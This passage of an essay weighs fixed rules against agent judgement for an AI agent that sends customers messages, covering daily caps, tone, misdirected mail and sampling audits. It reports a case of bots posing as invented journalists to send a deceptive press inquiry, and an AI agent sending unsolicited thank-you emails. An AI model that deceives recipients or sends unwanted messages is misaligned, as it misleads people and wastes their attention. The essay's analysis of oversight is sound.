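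The comparison with a senior professional is weaker here. A company that trusts an employee's judgement has chosen the employee, can watch the work, and bears many of the consequences of mistakes. Berg didn't choose the agent and can't see its reasoning. If the shop promises her at most one message a day, she knows what to expect and can tell when the shop breaks its promise. She couldn't tell whether it had kept a promise that its agent would use good judgement. The advantages that Anthropic sees in rules therefore matter more to her than to the operator, especially since an agent can repeat one misjudgement in thousands of messages.

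The argument has limits, because rigid rules can harm strangers too. If the recall notice for Berg's new heater has to wait until tomorrow, she is at risk overnight. A predictable limit can also still allow 365 unwanted messages a year. Predictability is a good reason to fix the maximum in software and define the exceptions in advance, but it doesn't justify using the whole allowance. Whether today's message is worth sending remains a matter of judgement.

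### What no counter sees

The send record contains a person, a date and a status, so a message that is false, rude, pointless or misdirected looks the same in it as a good one.

A daily limit doesn't stop an agent from sending a single deceptive email. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes a press inquiry to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, from a reporter named Michael Chen, who reportedly didn't exist. The news site had published nearly 100 articles containing real quotes gathered by invented reporters. Software can prevent part of this deception by setting the sender's name itself, so that an agent can't sign as an invented person, but it can't check whether the rest of the email is true.

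Regulation F treats tone separately from frequency. A collector who stays within the permitted number of calls but leaves an obscene voicemail still breaks the law. A filter can block listed obscene words, but it would pass a politely worded insult such as "We understand that managing money is difficult for you."

**Relevance.** Willison shows another email from the Village, in which GPT-5.2 thanked The Carpentries, a group that teaches computing skills to researchers, for its open training. The subject line included "no reply needed". The email was courteous and didn't ask for anything, but someone still had to open it to find that out. A program would need to know what the recipient cares about to judge whether the email was worth sending.

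If Berg mistyped her address when she ordered, a stranger gets her messages, and the send record lists them under her name. In a similar case, the CFPB stops counting a debt collector's earlier calls as calls to the debtor once the collector learns that the number belongs to someone else, even though the stranger received them. The shop can reduce the risk of messaging a stranger by sending one message with a confirmation link and waiting for a click before sending more. If the stranger complains, the shop also has to put that address on the stop list without blocking Berg's correct one.

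Staff can check for all four faults by reading a random sample of the messages the agent has sent, and a total cap keeps this manageable. If the agent sends 200 messages a day, staff could read 50. If ten of the 200 contain a false claim, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one does, the chance is 25%. Sampling is therefore much more reliable for finding repeated faults than single mistakes. Staff read the messages only after people have received them, but they can still correct the agent's instructions or stop it before it sends the next day's 200.
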